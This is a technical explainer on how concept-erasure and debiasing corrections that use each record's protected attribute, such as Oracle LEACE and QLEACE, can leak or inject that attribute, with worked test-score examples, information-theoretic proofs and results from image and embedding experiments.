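# When corrections that use a protected attribute end up revealing it

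## How using an attribute to correct data can reveal it

Data about people usually contains traces of attributes that its holders would rather remove, such as sex, race or a diagnosis. A hospital may want to share scans without disclosing which patients had a certain treatment. A medical researcher may want a model to predict one illness without relying on signs of another. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed many methods for removing such traces, under names like debiasing, concept erasure, confound removal, anonymisation and fairness repair.

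Some of these methods adjust each record according to its value of the protected attribute, for example by subtracting one amount from women's scores and a different amount from men's. This adjustment can leave a pattern in the data. Comparing the two groups' averages afterwards shows no difference, but a more flexible model can use the pattern to recover the attribute, sometimes far more accurately than from the original data.

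Z is the attribute that someone wants to hide or neutralise. X is a record before the correction, such as a test score, a row of clinical measurements, or an embedding, which is the list of numbers a neural network computes from a text or an image. X′ is the record after the correction. An attacker, or probe, is a model trained to predict Z from X′. The term "attacker" does not imply bad intent, since a model trained for an innocent purpose can pick up the same trace of Z.

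### A worked example

Suppose pupils in two groups of equal size, A and B, sit a test marked in whole numbers. Group A averages 70.3 and group B 68.9, and within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Because the gap between the averages is small relative to the spread, an attacker who sees one score and guesses the more likely group is right about 53% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

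An analyst removes the gap by subtracting 0.7 from every score in group A and adding 0.7 to every score in group B, which brings both averages to the common mean of 69.6. But a pupil in group A who had 72 now has 71.3, and a pupil in group B who had 72 now has 72.7. Every score in group A ends in .3 and every score in group B ends in .7, so the decimal identifies each pupil's group.

Ordinary rounding removes the decimals but brings back a gap, now with group B ahead. Group A's scores all round down, to a mean of 69.3, and group B's all round up, to a mean of 69.9.

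In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) describe the same effect in medical data, where analysts routinely subtract from each measurement the part that a nuisance variable predicts. If the nuisance variable has two values, this means subtracting each group's mean. A yes/no measurement then goes from two possible values to four, two for each group. The same problem can affect other common whole-number data, such as ages in years and questionnaire answers.

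### Fitting a correction and applying it

Nearly every correction uses values of Z at some point, because the analyst has to find out how the groups differ. The risk of revealing Z depends on whether the correction needs Z again when it processes a record.

A label-free transformation, T(X), applies the same function of X to every record, though the analyst may have used labels to choose that function. Grouping all test scores into ten-point bands is label-free, even if the analyst chose the band width by studying groups A and B. A label-dependent transformation, T(X, Z), also needs each record's own value of Z. The shift of 0.7 is label-dependent because the pupil's group determines whether to add or subtract it. One practical test is whether the procedure would still run if the Z column were deleted.

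Some methods for erasing a concept from embeddings need the protected attribute for every embedding they are applied to, and others do not. The AI research group EleutherAI has published one of each. Descriptions of a method do not always make clear which kind it is. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that post-hoc orthogonalisation, which regresses embeddings on protected attributes and subtracts the fitted part, requires those attributes for every embedding that the data holder releases.

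### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the form that Tulsiani (2025) gives in *Information and Coding Theory*, applied to a record and its attribute, it is

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H(Z), the entropy of Z, is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the record, and H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For two groups of equal size, H(Z) is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is never negative, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* includes the proof that it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. Requiring I(X′; Z) to be zero is therefore a strict standard, because no attacker can then do better than guess.

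The data processing inequality is the theorem that a function of X alone cannot carry more information about Z than X does:

I(T(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

The proof takes one line:

H(Z | X) = H(Z | X, T(X)) ≤ H(Z | T(X))

The equality holds because anyone who has X can compute T(X), so also giving them T(X) adds no information about the attribute. The inequality holds because removing X and leaving only T(X) cannot reduce uncertainty about the attribute. Therefore, no label-free transformation, however badly chosen, can add information about the attribute.

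For T(X, Z) the proof breaks at its first step. Someone who holds a score of 72 and does not know the group cannot compute the corrected score, which may be 71.3 or 72.7, and learning which of them it is settles the matter. One can still apply the theorem to the pair (X, Z), since the corrected record is a function of that pair, but the bound it yields is useless:

I(T(X, Z); Z) ≤ I((X, Z); Z) = H(Z)

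The ceiling is now everything there is to know about Z.

A correction can lose the guarantee without leaking the attribute. In an example from Tulsiani's notes, with the variables renamed, X is a fair coin toss coded 0 or 1, Z is an independent attribute with the same two values, and the correction flips X whenever Z is 1. The result is still a fair coin toss in both groups, so an attacker who sees only the result learns nothing about Z. But anyone who has both the original and the corrected record can find Z by comparing them.

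The inequality bounds what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract, but real readers have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with encryption. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could have recovered the text anyway, but it makes the message usable to ordinary readers. The paper defines a version of mutual information relative to a particular family of predictors and shows that computation can increase it. So a label-free correction can still make Z easier for a given attacker to find, by bringing out information already in the data.

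Rounding the test scores does this on a small scale. The figures below follow from the bell-curve assumption.

| Scores | Mean of A | Mean of B | Best guess of group | Information about group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3 | 68.9 | 53% | about 0.0035 bits |
| After the shift | 69.6 | 69.6 | 100% | 1 bit |
| Shifted, then rounded | 69.3 | 69.9 | 51% | under 0.001 bits |

Rounding takes only the shifted score as input, so the inequality applies to that step, and the information about the group falls from one bit to almost none. But an attacker who could compare only averages would see no difference before rounding and a difference of 0.6 after it.

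### Linear guardedness and its limits

Mutual information is hard to estimate for records with hundreds of features, so much of the work on erasing attributes aims at a weaker condition. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines X′ as linearly guarding Z when, for any convex loss, no affine predictor of Z from X′ (a weighted sum of the features plus a constant) has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

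They proved that this holds if and only if every group has the same mean, E[X′ | Z = z] = E[X′] for every value z, or equivalently, every feature has zero covariance with Z. Jensen's inequality implies that, under a convex loss, replacing each record's prediction with the average prediction for its group cannot raise the expected loss. For an affine predictor, that average is the prediction at the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, every record then gets the same prediction, so no affine predictor can beat a constant. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant predictor gives a lower cross-entropy than any constant.

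The result is useful because it reduces a claim about infinitely many predictors to a comparison of averages. The shifted test scores have the same average in both groups, so a logistic regression trained to predict the group from them gives every pupil a probability of one half, even though the decimals reveal each pupil's group.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can use predictors that are not affine. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that a little extra flexibility is enough to recover the attribute. For example, four clusters of points might each occupy one quadrant of a plane, with diagonally opposite clusters belonging to the same group. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so the data is linearly guarded, but a classifier with four outputs can still identify a point's quadrant, which determines its group.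 They used a linear method to remove gender from embeddings of short biographies, then recovered it perfectly with purpose-built classifiers that had four to eight outputs.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure against nonlinear predictors as still largely an open problem. Even when a nonlinear attack fails, the failure is weak evidence that the erasure worked. In one experiment in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks did no better than chance at recovering an attribute from data that an encoder had processed, while a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy on the same data. Once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks performed about as well as the support vector machine. They had failed earlier because they were hard to train, not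 because the information was missing.

Even a linear predictor can be accurate when its loss is close to that of guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always assigns a probability just above one half to the correct group. If that probability is 0.51, the cross-entropy is 0.673, close to the 0.693 of a pure guess, yet the classifier is never wrong. A data holder who accepts data as "nearly guarded" based on loss could be accepting data from which a classifier can identify the group every time.

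Group membership can still be guessed accurately when the groups' means are exactly equal. Suppose nine in ten members of group A have the value 1 and the tenth has −9, while in group B nine in ten have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both means are zero, but guessing A for every positive value and B for every negative one is right 90% of the time. Used as a score, the value has an AUROC of 0.81, which means that it ranks a random member of A above a random member of B 81% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. As He and colleagues explain, a linear score can be informative by this measure even when the means are equal. A logistic regression fitted to the same data would output a constant and score exactly 0.5, so an auditor who tried only that would miss the leak.

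The guarantee also does not automatically extend to new records. The analyst estimates the group means from a sample, and the correction makes them equal in that sample, but next year's pupils will differ a little. According to He and colleagues, a linear probe's score of 0.5 on the data used for fitting is no evidence about other data, because the method forces that score. Ravfogel and colleagues left finite-sample guarantees to future research. If the school applies the same shifts to next year's whole-number marks, the averages may no longer match, but the decimals will still separate the groups perfectly.

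### Residual and injected leakage

An attacker who infers Z from corrected data can draw on two sources of information. Residual leakage is information about Z that was in the original data and survived the correction. Injected leakage is information about Z that the correction added. Hamdan and colleagues make this distinction for medical data, where analysts already knew that some of a nuisance variable's influence could remain after they tried to remove it, but had paid little attention to the chance that the removal might add some.

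The chain rule for mutual information puts a bound on the two together:

I(X′; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X′; Z | X)

The first term on the right is what the original record already disclosed. The second is what the corrected record adds for someone who also has the original. A label-free correction makes the second term zero, so all of its leakage is residual, as in the biographies from which a linear method had removed gender. For the test scores, the first term is 0.0035 bits and the second is the rest of the full bit, so almost all of that leakage is injected. The sum of the two terms is only an upper limit on what the corrected record discloses by itself. In the coin-toss example, the second term is a whole bit, but the corrected record alone discloses nothing.

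EleutherAI calls it backfire when Z is easier to extract after the correction than before. Backfire is a warning sign of injection but not proof, because a label-free step can also make existing information easier for an attacker to use. Better prediction of some other target is even more ambiguous evidence. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, models predicted people's results on a cognitive test slightly better after the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education. The researchers inferred that the removal had injected information about those three variables, which were strongly correlated with the results. They may well be right, but the differences were small, and Hamdan and colleagues note that removing a nuisance variable can also improve prediction legitimately, by uncovering a signal that it had masked.

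The two kinds of leakage need different remedies. An analyst can try to reduce residual leakage with a more thorough correction of the same sort. If the correction itself causes the leakage, a more elaborate version that still uses each record's label may add more traces of Z, so the analyst has to change how the method uses Z.

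## Erasing a concept from embeddings with the true label

The correction that subtracted 0.7 from group A's test scores and added 0.7 to group B's is the simplest case of Oracle LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from embeddings. EleutherAI derived it as a companion to LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Both methods make the groups' means equal while changing the data as little as they can, but only Oracle LEACE needs each record's label.

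### How LEACE works

An analyst fits LEACE to records whose attributes are known. The fit uses the mean embedding μ, the matrix Σ_XX of covariances between features, and the matrix Σ_XZ of covariances between each feature and the attribute. Correcting a record then takes three steps:

1. Whiten it: subtract μ and multiply by W = Σ_XX^(−1/2). Across the dataset, the resulting features have unit variance and no correlation with one another.
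2. Project: remove the part of the whitened record that lies along the columns of WΣ_XZ, which are the directions that covary with Z. An attribute with two values has only one such direction, however many features there are.
3. Unwhiten it: multiply by the inverse of W and add μ back.

If P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions to remove, the whole procedure is one affine map:

r(X) = X − W⁻¹PW(X − μ)

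P leaves the columns of WΣ_XZ as they are, since they already lie in the space onto which it projects. The covariance with Z therefore vanishes:

Cov(r(X), Z) = Σ_XZ − W⁻¹PWΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ − W⁻¹WΣ_XZ = 0

The result is therefore linearly guarded. The analyst needs labels to find P but not to apply the map r to new records.

Projecting without whitening would also equalise the means, but it would usually change the data more. Suppose pupils sit a maths test and a reading test, each with a standard deviation of about 10, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The groups differ by 1.4 points in maths and not at all in reading. A plain projection would remove the gap by giving every pupil the average maths score, a typical (root-mean-square) change of 10 points. LEACE instead gives each pupil the maths score that a straight-line fit predicts from reading. These predictions have no group gap,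 because reading has none, and they typically differ from the true scores by 6 points. *LEACE* proves that no other affine map removes all covariance with the label with a smaller mean squared change.

The attribute can survive in forms that a linear predictor cannot use. He and colleagues found that, after LEACE, small neural networks still recovered attributes of people in face photographs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. Newer nonlinear erasers can do better on some data. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear probe were at most 3.1 percentage points more accurate at identifying gender from biographies than always guessing the same gender.

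### Adding the true label

LEACE can use only the record itself. Oracle LEACE also uses the record's label, and its formula is

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

Here Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the attribute, and the superscript + marks a pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The subtracted term is the prediction for the record from a least-squares regression of X on Z, minus the overall mean. The result is the residual of that regression plus the overall mean. The regression predicts the embedding from the attribute, the reverse of what a probe does.

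To see why this is the smallest possible change, call the subtracted term A, so that X = X′ + A. The corrected record has zero covariance with Z, because

Cov(X′, Z) = Σ_XZ − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ Σ_ZZ = 0

Now let Y be any other corrected version of X that has zero covariance with Z. The change it makes is X − Y = A + (X′ − Y). A is a linear function of Z with mean zero, and X′ − Y is uncorrelated with Z, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their mean squares add:

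E‖X − Y‖² = E‖A‖² + E‖X′ − Y‖²

The total is smallest when Y equals X′. The argument puts no limit on how Y depends on the record or its label. LEACE's output is one of the candidates for Y, so Oracle LEACE never changes the data more than LEACE does. EleutherAI showed that the result also holds when some features, or combinations of features, count more than others in measuring the change.

For an attribute coded 0 or 1, the formula becomes a shift. Let p be the share of records with Z = 1, and let δ be the difference in means, E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]. Then Σ_XZ = p(1 − p)δ and Σ_ZZ = p(1 − p), which gives

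X′ = X + (p − Z)δ

When the groups are the same size, every record with Z = 0 moves by δ/2 and every record with Z = 1 moves by −δ/2, so the group means meet halfway. When the sizes differ, records in the smaller group move further. If one record in ten has Z = 1, those records move by −0.9δ and the others by 0.1δ.

In the example with two tests, Oracle LEACE shifts each maths score by 0.7 points, while LEACE typically changes it by 6. When the attribute has two values, both methods move records along δ, but the distance under LEACE depends on a linear estimate of Z from the record, which is mostly noise when the groups overlap heavily. For such an attribute, the mean squared change under Oracle LEACE equals the mean squared change under LEACE multiplied by R², the share of the variance in Z that a linear regression on X explains. R² is about 1.4% for the two tests.

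So using the true label saves the most when the attribute is least linearly predictable from the record. If nonlinear predictors can't find much either, a correction that depends on the label can also add the most information about the attribute to such data.

EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* offers a compromise. It replaces the true label with f(x) = E[Z | X = x], which for a 0/1 attribute is the probability that a record like this one has Z = 1:

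r(x) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ff⁺ (f(x) − E[Z])

Σ_ff is the covariance matrix of f(X). Among all functions of the record alone, including nonlinear ones, this method makes the smallest change that reaches zero covariance. It is label-free, so the data processing inequality applies. Estimating f is hard when records have hundreds of features, and EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to do it. The gain over LEACE also depends on how much better a nonlinear estimate of Z is than a linear one, and for the two tests the gain would be almost nothing.

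### The warning against retraining

EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can increase the information about the concept Z that nonlinear models can extract, even though it removes all the information that linear models can extract. It therefore advises against training deep neural networks on the corrected data and recommends ordinary LEACE for that use. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the corrected data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

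The post gives no accuracy figures for these experiments and names no datasets or networks, so it is evidence that backfire happens, but not of how large or common it is. The 2023 LEACE paper derives the same formula in an appendix but doesn't include the warning.

According to EleutherAI, the transformation transmits information about Z because it depends on Z. As in the coin-toss example, this dependence can cause a leak but doesn't always. If both groups follow bell curves of the same shape and the analyst knows δ exactly, the shift makes the two distributions identical, so an attacker can learn nothing about Z from the shifted embeddings.

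Real embeddings often have features that make a shift visible. Many neural networks replace negative values with zero inside their layers, so a feature may be exactly 0 for thousands of records. After Oracle LEACE with balanced groups, those zeros become δᵢ/2 in one group and −δᵢ/2 in the other, where δᵢ is the gap in that feature. A network can learn to recognise the two values, much as an attacker could read the decimals of the shifted test scores. Black pixels in images would reveal the group too.

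Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested close relatives of Oracle LEACE but not Oracle LEACE itself. They saw backfire with an eraser that equalises covariances as well as means and also needs each record's label. They also trained image classifiers on data from which LEACE had erased the image's class, which here plays the part of the protected attribute. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is higher when a network needs more examples to reach a low loss. On normalised CIFAR-10 photographs, LEACE raised this area from 7.14 to 8.49 for a simple feedforward network. For ConvNeXt V2, a more modern design, it rose only from 5.09 to 5.20, less than the reported uncertainty. LEACE did not backfire in these experiments, but it gave little protection against ConvNeXt V2.

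The closest test of Oracle LEACE comes from He and colleagues, who examined post-hoc orthogonalisation of chest X-ray embeddings. This method uses the same regression and subtraction as Oracle LEACE, apart from a constant. After the correction, neural networks trained on the embeddings were better at identifying which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube. Their AUROC rose by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the model that produced the embeddings.

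EleutherAI suspects that Oracle LEACE is most useful for removing a concept from the internal activations of a frozen model. Such a model isn't retrained on the corrected data, so it has had no chance to learn to recognise the shift. The method therefore suits interpretability research, where experimenters remove a concept from a network to see how its behaviour changes, and usually have a label for every input. It is riskier for releasing data, because the data holder cannot stop a recipient from training a new model on it.

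### A shift estimated from noise

Oracle LEACE can reveal the attribute even in data with no repeated values and no real difference between the groups, because the analyst has to estimate δ from a sample. A constructed example, with figures calculated rather than measured in an experiment, shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose each embedding consists of 768 independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whichever group the record belongs to. The true δ is zero, and no attacker can do better than chance. An analyst who does not know this estimates δ from 100 records per group. In each coordinate, the difference between the two sample means has variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. Over 768 coordinates, the expected squared length is 768 × 0.02 = 15.4, so the small errors add up to an estimated difference with a length of about 3.9.

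The analyst then applies the correction to new records, using their labels. This moves records with Z = 0 by half the estimated difference in one direction and records with Z = 1 by the same amount in the opposite direction. The centres of the two groups, which coincided before, are now 3.9 standard deviations apart. An attacker who knows the direction can measure each record's position along it and guess the label from which side of the midpoint between the centres the record falls on. Each centre lies 1.96 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the attacker is right about 97.5% of the time.

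An attacker who does not know the direction can estimate it from the difference between the group means, given labels for 100 corrected records per group. The attacker would then classify further records correctly about 92% of the time.

The error shrinks slowly as the amount of fitting data grows. With d features and n fitting records per group, the estimated difference has length of about √(2d/n), and an attacker who knows its direction has accuracy Φ(√(d/(2n))), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

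| Fitting records per group | Length of the estimated difference | Attacker's accuracy on new records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.92 | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 52% |

The smallest sample in the table is realistic for rare groups. He and colleagues used embeddings of the same length, and one part of their hospital data had only about 100 patients with a chest tube for estimating a direction.

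This trace is linear, unlike the one in the decimals of the test scores. An auditor would find it immediately by comparing group means, provided the records were new and not the ones used for fitting.

LEACE fitted to the same 200 records would also pick out a meaningless direction, but it would apply the same transformation to new records from both groups. Because the two groups had the same distribution before the correction, they would have the same distribution after it, and the attacker's accuracy would stay at 50%.

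When the groups really differ, LEACE also has an estimation error. He and colleagues calculate that, for a strong difference, the part that LEACE fails to remove from new data has a squared length of about (d − 1)/(Np(1 − p)), where N is the total number of fitting records and distances are in whitened coordinates. With 200 balanced records and 768 features, this is 15.3, almost the same as the error in Oracle LEACE's shift. However, LEACE's error leaves residual leakage, which is limited by what the original records disclosed, while the leakage injected by the error in Oracle LEACE's shift has no such limit.

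LEACE's protection applies to new records, for which the map is fixed in advance. The labels of the records used to fit the map do affect it, which matters when there are few records. After either correction, the two groups of fitting records have exactly the same mean. With 200 records of noise and 768 features, no other division of the records into two sets has this property. So anyone who holds the whole corrected set can use linear algebra to find the two groups without any labels, but can't tell which group is which. A data holder can avoid this by fitting LEACE on one set of records and releasing another.

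## Equalising class means and covariances in image data

Oracle LEACE makes the groups' means equal but leaves their covariances unchanged, so a predictor that can use squares and products of features may still tell the groups apart. Quirke and Belrose derived an eraser, QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), that equalises the covariances as well. They tested it on labelled images, with the image's class, such as ship or frog, as Z. An image's class is not sensitive information, but the mechanism is the same as for a protected attribute.

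### The order in which networks learn statistics

The experiment grew out of research on how neural networks learn. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first tell classes apart by their means and covariances. They use higher-order statistics, such as skewness (how lopsided a distribution is), only later in training. Researchers call this the distributional simplicity bias.

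In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on photographs of one class edited to have the mean and covariance of another. Early in training, the classifiers often assigned these photographs to the class whose statistics they had been given. ConvNeXt V2 did so more than 40% of the time after about 1,000 training steps, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The effect faded with further training.

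Later experiments support the same order. In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026), networks first used means and covariances, then gained accuracy from skewness and kurtosis (the weight of a distribution's tails). *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separates these two kinds of information in images and calculates how many examples a network needs to use each. The cause is less certain. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be simple.

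Quirke and Belrose asked whether networks can still learn the classes after the class means and covariances are equalised. They first proved that no quadratic predictor can, where a quadratic predictor is any weighted sum of the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The proof is the same as for linear guardedness, except that the classes must have equal covariances as well as equal means, because a quadratic predictor's average over a class depends on both.

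### A separate map for each class

QLEACE relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Movement here means the mean squared distance that records move. Its smallest possible value is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, and a function that achieves it is called an optimal transport map.

Suppose that one pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in class A, and a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 40 in class B. The classes are equally common. To equalise them with the least total movement, the analyst sends both to their Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from the two. For a single feature that follows a bell curve in each class, Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015),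 in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, show that the barycentre's standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations. Its mean is the average of their means. The target therefore has mean 120 and standard deviation 30, and the two maps are

T_A(x) = 120 + 1.5(x − 100)

T_B(x) = 120 + 0.75(x − 140)

With many features, the map for class i uses the class's mean mᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, and the barycentre's mean m̄ and covariance matrix Σ̄:

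Tᵢ(x) = m̄ + Aᵢ(x − mᵢ)

Aᵢ = Σᵢ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ^(1/2) Σ̄ Σᵢ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σᵢ^(−1/2)

Multiplying out AᵢΣᵢAᵢ gives Σ̄, so every class ends with the same covariance. Other matrices would also do this, but Aᵢ moves the records least. *Representation Surgery* (2024) uses the same kind of map to steer a model's internal representations from one concept towards another.

The barycentre's mean is the average of the class means, weighted by λᵢ, the share of records in each class. Its covariance is the solution of

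Σ̄ = λ₁(Σ̄^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ̄^(1/2))^(1/2) + … + λₖ(Σ̄^(1/2) Σₖ Σ̄^(1/2))^(1/2)

Because Σ̄ appears on both sides, the analyst has to find it by repeated approximation. If R(S) is the right-hand side with a guess S in place of Σ̄, the next guess is S^(−1/2) R(S)² S^(−1/2). Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues proved that these guesses converge to Σ̄ from any positive definite starting matrix.

These equations describe the barycentre of bell curves, but QLEACE is also optimal for photographs, which do not follow bell curves. The Wasserstein distance between any two distributions is at least the distance between bell curves with their means and covariances, and an affine map of the form above attains that minimum. QLEACE therefore makes the smallest mean squared change of any method that gives all classes the same mean and covariance. When the classes already share a covariance matrix, Aᵢ leaves distances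 unchanged and QLEACE reduces to Oracle LEACE's shift. Like Oracle LEACE, it needs the true label of every record.

### What the maps leave behind and what they add

An affine map can shift, stretch and slant a distribution, but it cannot make a skewed one symmetric. If brightness is skewed in class B and symmetric in class A, it stays that way after the correction gives both classes a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30. This difference in shape is residual leakage, which an attacker can use to help infer the class. If brightness were normally distributed in both classes, the correction would make the two distributions identical, and brightness would no longer reveal the class.

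The maps that equalise the second moments can also create differences in higher moments. Suppose both classes start with the same nonzero third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean. T_A multiplies it by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and T_B by 0.75³, or about 0.42, so class A's third moment becomes eight times class B's.

Quirke and Belrose explain geometrically how QLEACE injects information. An image with d pixel values, each between 0 and 255, is a point inside a d-dimensional cube. Each class has its own map, which turns the cube into a different slanted box. In the one-pixel example, a black pixel becomes −30 in class A and 15 in class B. Class A's mapped values can run from −30 to 352.5, but class B's only from 15 to 206.25, so any value outside class B's range must come from class A.

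A real image offers many more clues. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An attacker who knew the ten maps could undo each in turn and see which one gave 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, which a wrong map would almost never do. The corrected image therefore identifies its class almost with certainty, whatever the original photograph looked like. A network in training does not have the maps and must learn the shapes of the boxes from examples. Belrose and colleagues had already suggested that networks might quickly adapt to the limits on pixel values.

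Sampling error can leave a further trace, as it does in Oracle LEACE. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is few for estimating a covariance matrix with 3,072 rows. If the pixel values were independent with true variance 1 in every class, a standard result on random matrices implies that the covariance estimated from 5,000 images would still have variances from about 0.05 to 3.2 in different directions. These errors would differ between classes, so each class's map would stretch new images differently.

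To reduce such errors, Belrose and colleagues used an estimator designed for large covariance matrices. They also assembled CIFARNet, a larger collection with 20,000 images per class. But its images have four times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10's, so it has about as many images per pixel value. The experiments with QLEACE do not show how much of the injected leakage comes from sampling error and how much from the boxes.

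### Measuring how hard the classes are to learn

Quirke and Belrose used CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. On all three they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are feedforward networks with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and LeNets, early convolutional networks that apply the same small filters across the whole image. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern designs, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, which learns how patches of an image relate to one another. They varied the networks' width and depth and averaged the results over five random seeds.

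Their main measure was prequential description length. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, recommend description length over a probe's accuracy because it also reflects the effort needed to reach that accuracy. They define it through a sender who has images and labels and a receiver who has only the images. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible:

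1. Both sides agree on a network and a way of training it.
2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, and a label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until none remain.

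If pᵢ is the network's prediction after i blocks and there are S blocks in all, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p_(S−1)(block S)]

A network that learns from few examples predicts the later blocks well, so the total is small. Quirke and Belrose compute this total as the area under the learning curve, using the loss on held-out images. They give no units, so the figures are useful only for comparison. They also report the final loss after training on the full dataset.

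### When QLEACE backfired

LEACE slowed learning for every type of network, while the effect of QLEACE depended on the network and the dataset. The table shows description lengths on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value first scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Higher figures mean slower learning.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
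| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

The reported uncertainties are 0.28 or less, except for Swin after ALF-QLEACE, where the figure is 1.20.

QLEACE raised the MLP's description length by 60% but cut ConvNeXt's by two thirds, meaning that ConvNeXt learned the classes far more easily from the corrected images than from the originals. A data holder who tested the corrected images only with an MLP would conclude that QLEACE hid the classes better than any of the alternatives.

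The amount of training mattered as much as the design. During the early epochs, or passes through the training images, QLEACE slowed Swin and ConvNeXt more than any other eraser did. After about 16 epochs their loss fell sharply, ending below that of networks trained on unedited photographs. A test stopped after ten epochs would have missed this drop. The delay is consistent with the order in which networks learn, since QLEACE removes the differences they normally use first and adds information of a kind they normally use later.

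Swin's results show why one measure is not enough. Its final loss was lower on QLEACE-edited data than on unedited data, so by that measure QLEACE backfired, but its description length rose from 8.18 to 9.08. Quirke and Belrose attribute the rise to the long early phase of high loss.

QLEACE also backfired with simple networks on CIFARNet, where every MLP with two or three layers reached a lower loss after QLEACE than on the original images. On CIFAR-10, QLEACE generally slowed learning in feedforward networks more than LEACE did. The effect was larger in deep MLPs than in shallow ones when they used the common ReLU activation function, but two other types of MLP showed the opposite pattern. Convolution alone does not explain ConvNeXt's success, because LeNet is also convolutional and QLEACE slowed its learning considerably.

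QLEACE is not a way to build a better classifier, because correcting a new photograph requires knowing its class, which is what the classifier is meant to predict. A sample image of a ship also suggests that QLEACE did not help the networks by making objects clearer. It made the ship harder for a person to recognise, while LEACE barely affected it.

### Two alternatives to QLEACE

Quirke and Belrose designed approximate label-free QLEACE, or ALF-QLEACE, to avoid injecting information. It starts with LEACE, which equalises the class means. It then finds the single direction in which any class's covariance matrix differs most from the average over all classes, and projects that direction out of every image, whatever its class. It recalculates the covariances and repeats the search and projection as many times as the analyst chooses.

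Every image goes through the same projections, so by the data processing inequality the projections cannot add information about the class. But making the covariances exactly equal in this way could mean removing every direction, which would erase the whole image, so the analyst has to stop while some differences remain.

In most cases ALF-QLEACE slowed learning less than LEACE did, even though it begins with LEACE and then removes more. Quirke and Belrose suspect that the directions it removes tend to be those in which the images vary most. Removing them would even out the variance of the data, which usually helps networks train. They compare this to data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of images to improve a network's performance.

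If that explanation is right, scaling all pixel values to the same variance beforehand should reduce the advantage. The table partly supports this. On scaled images, the MLP and LeNet learned more slowly after ALF-QLEACE than after LEACE. ConvNeXt still learned faster after ALF-QLEACE, and the uncertainty for Swin is too large to tell which method led to faster learning.

ConvNeXt's figure after ALF-QLEACE is 4.92, slightly below the 5.09 for unedited images. This is a small backfire without injection. The drop after QLEACE is twenty times as large, so easier training is unlikely to explain it.

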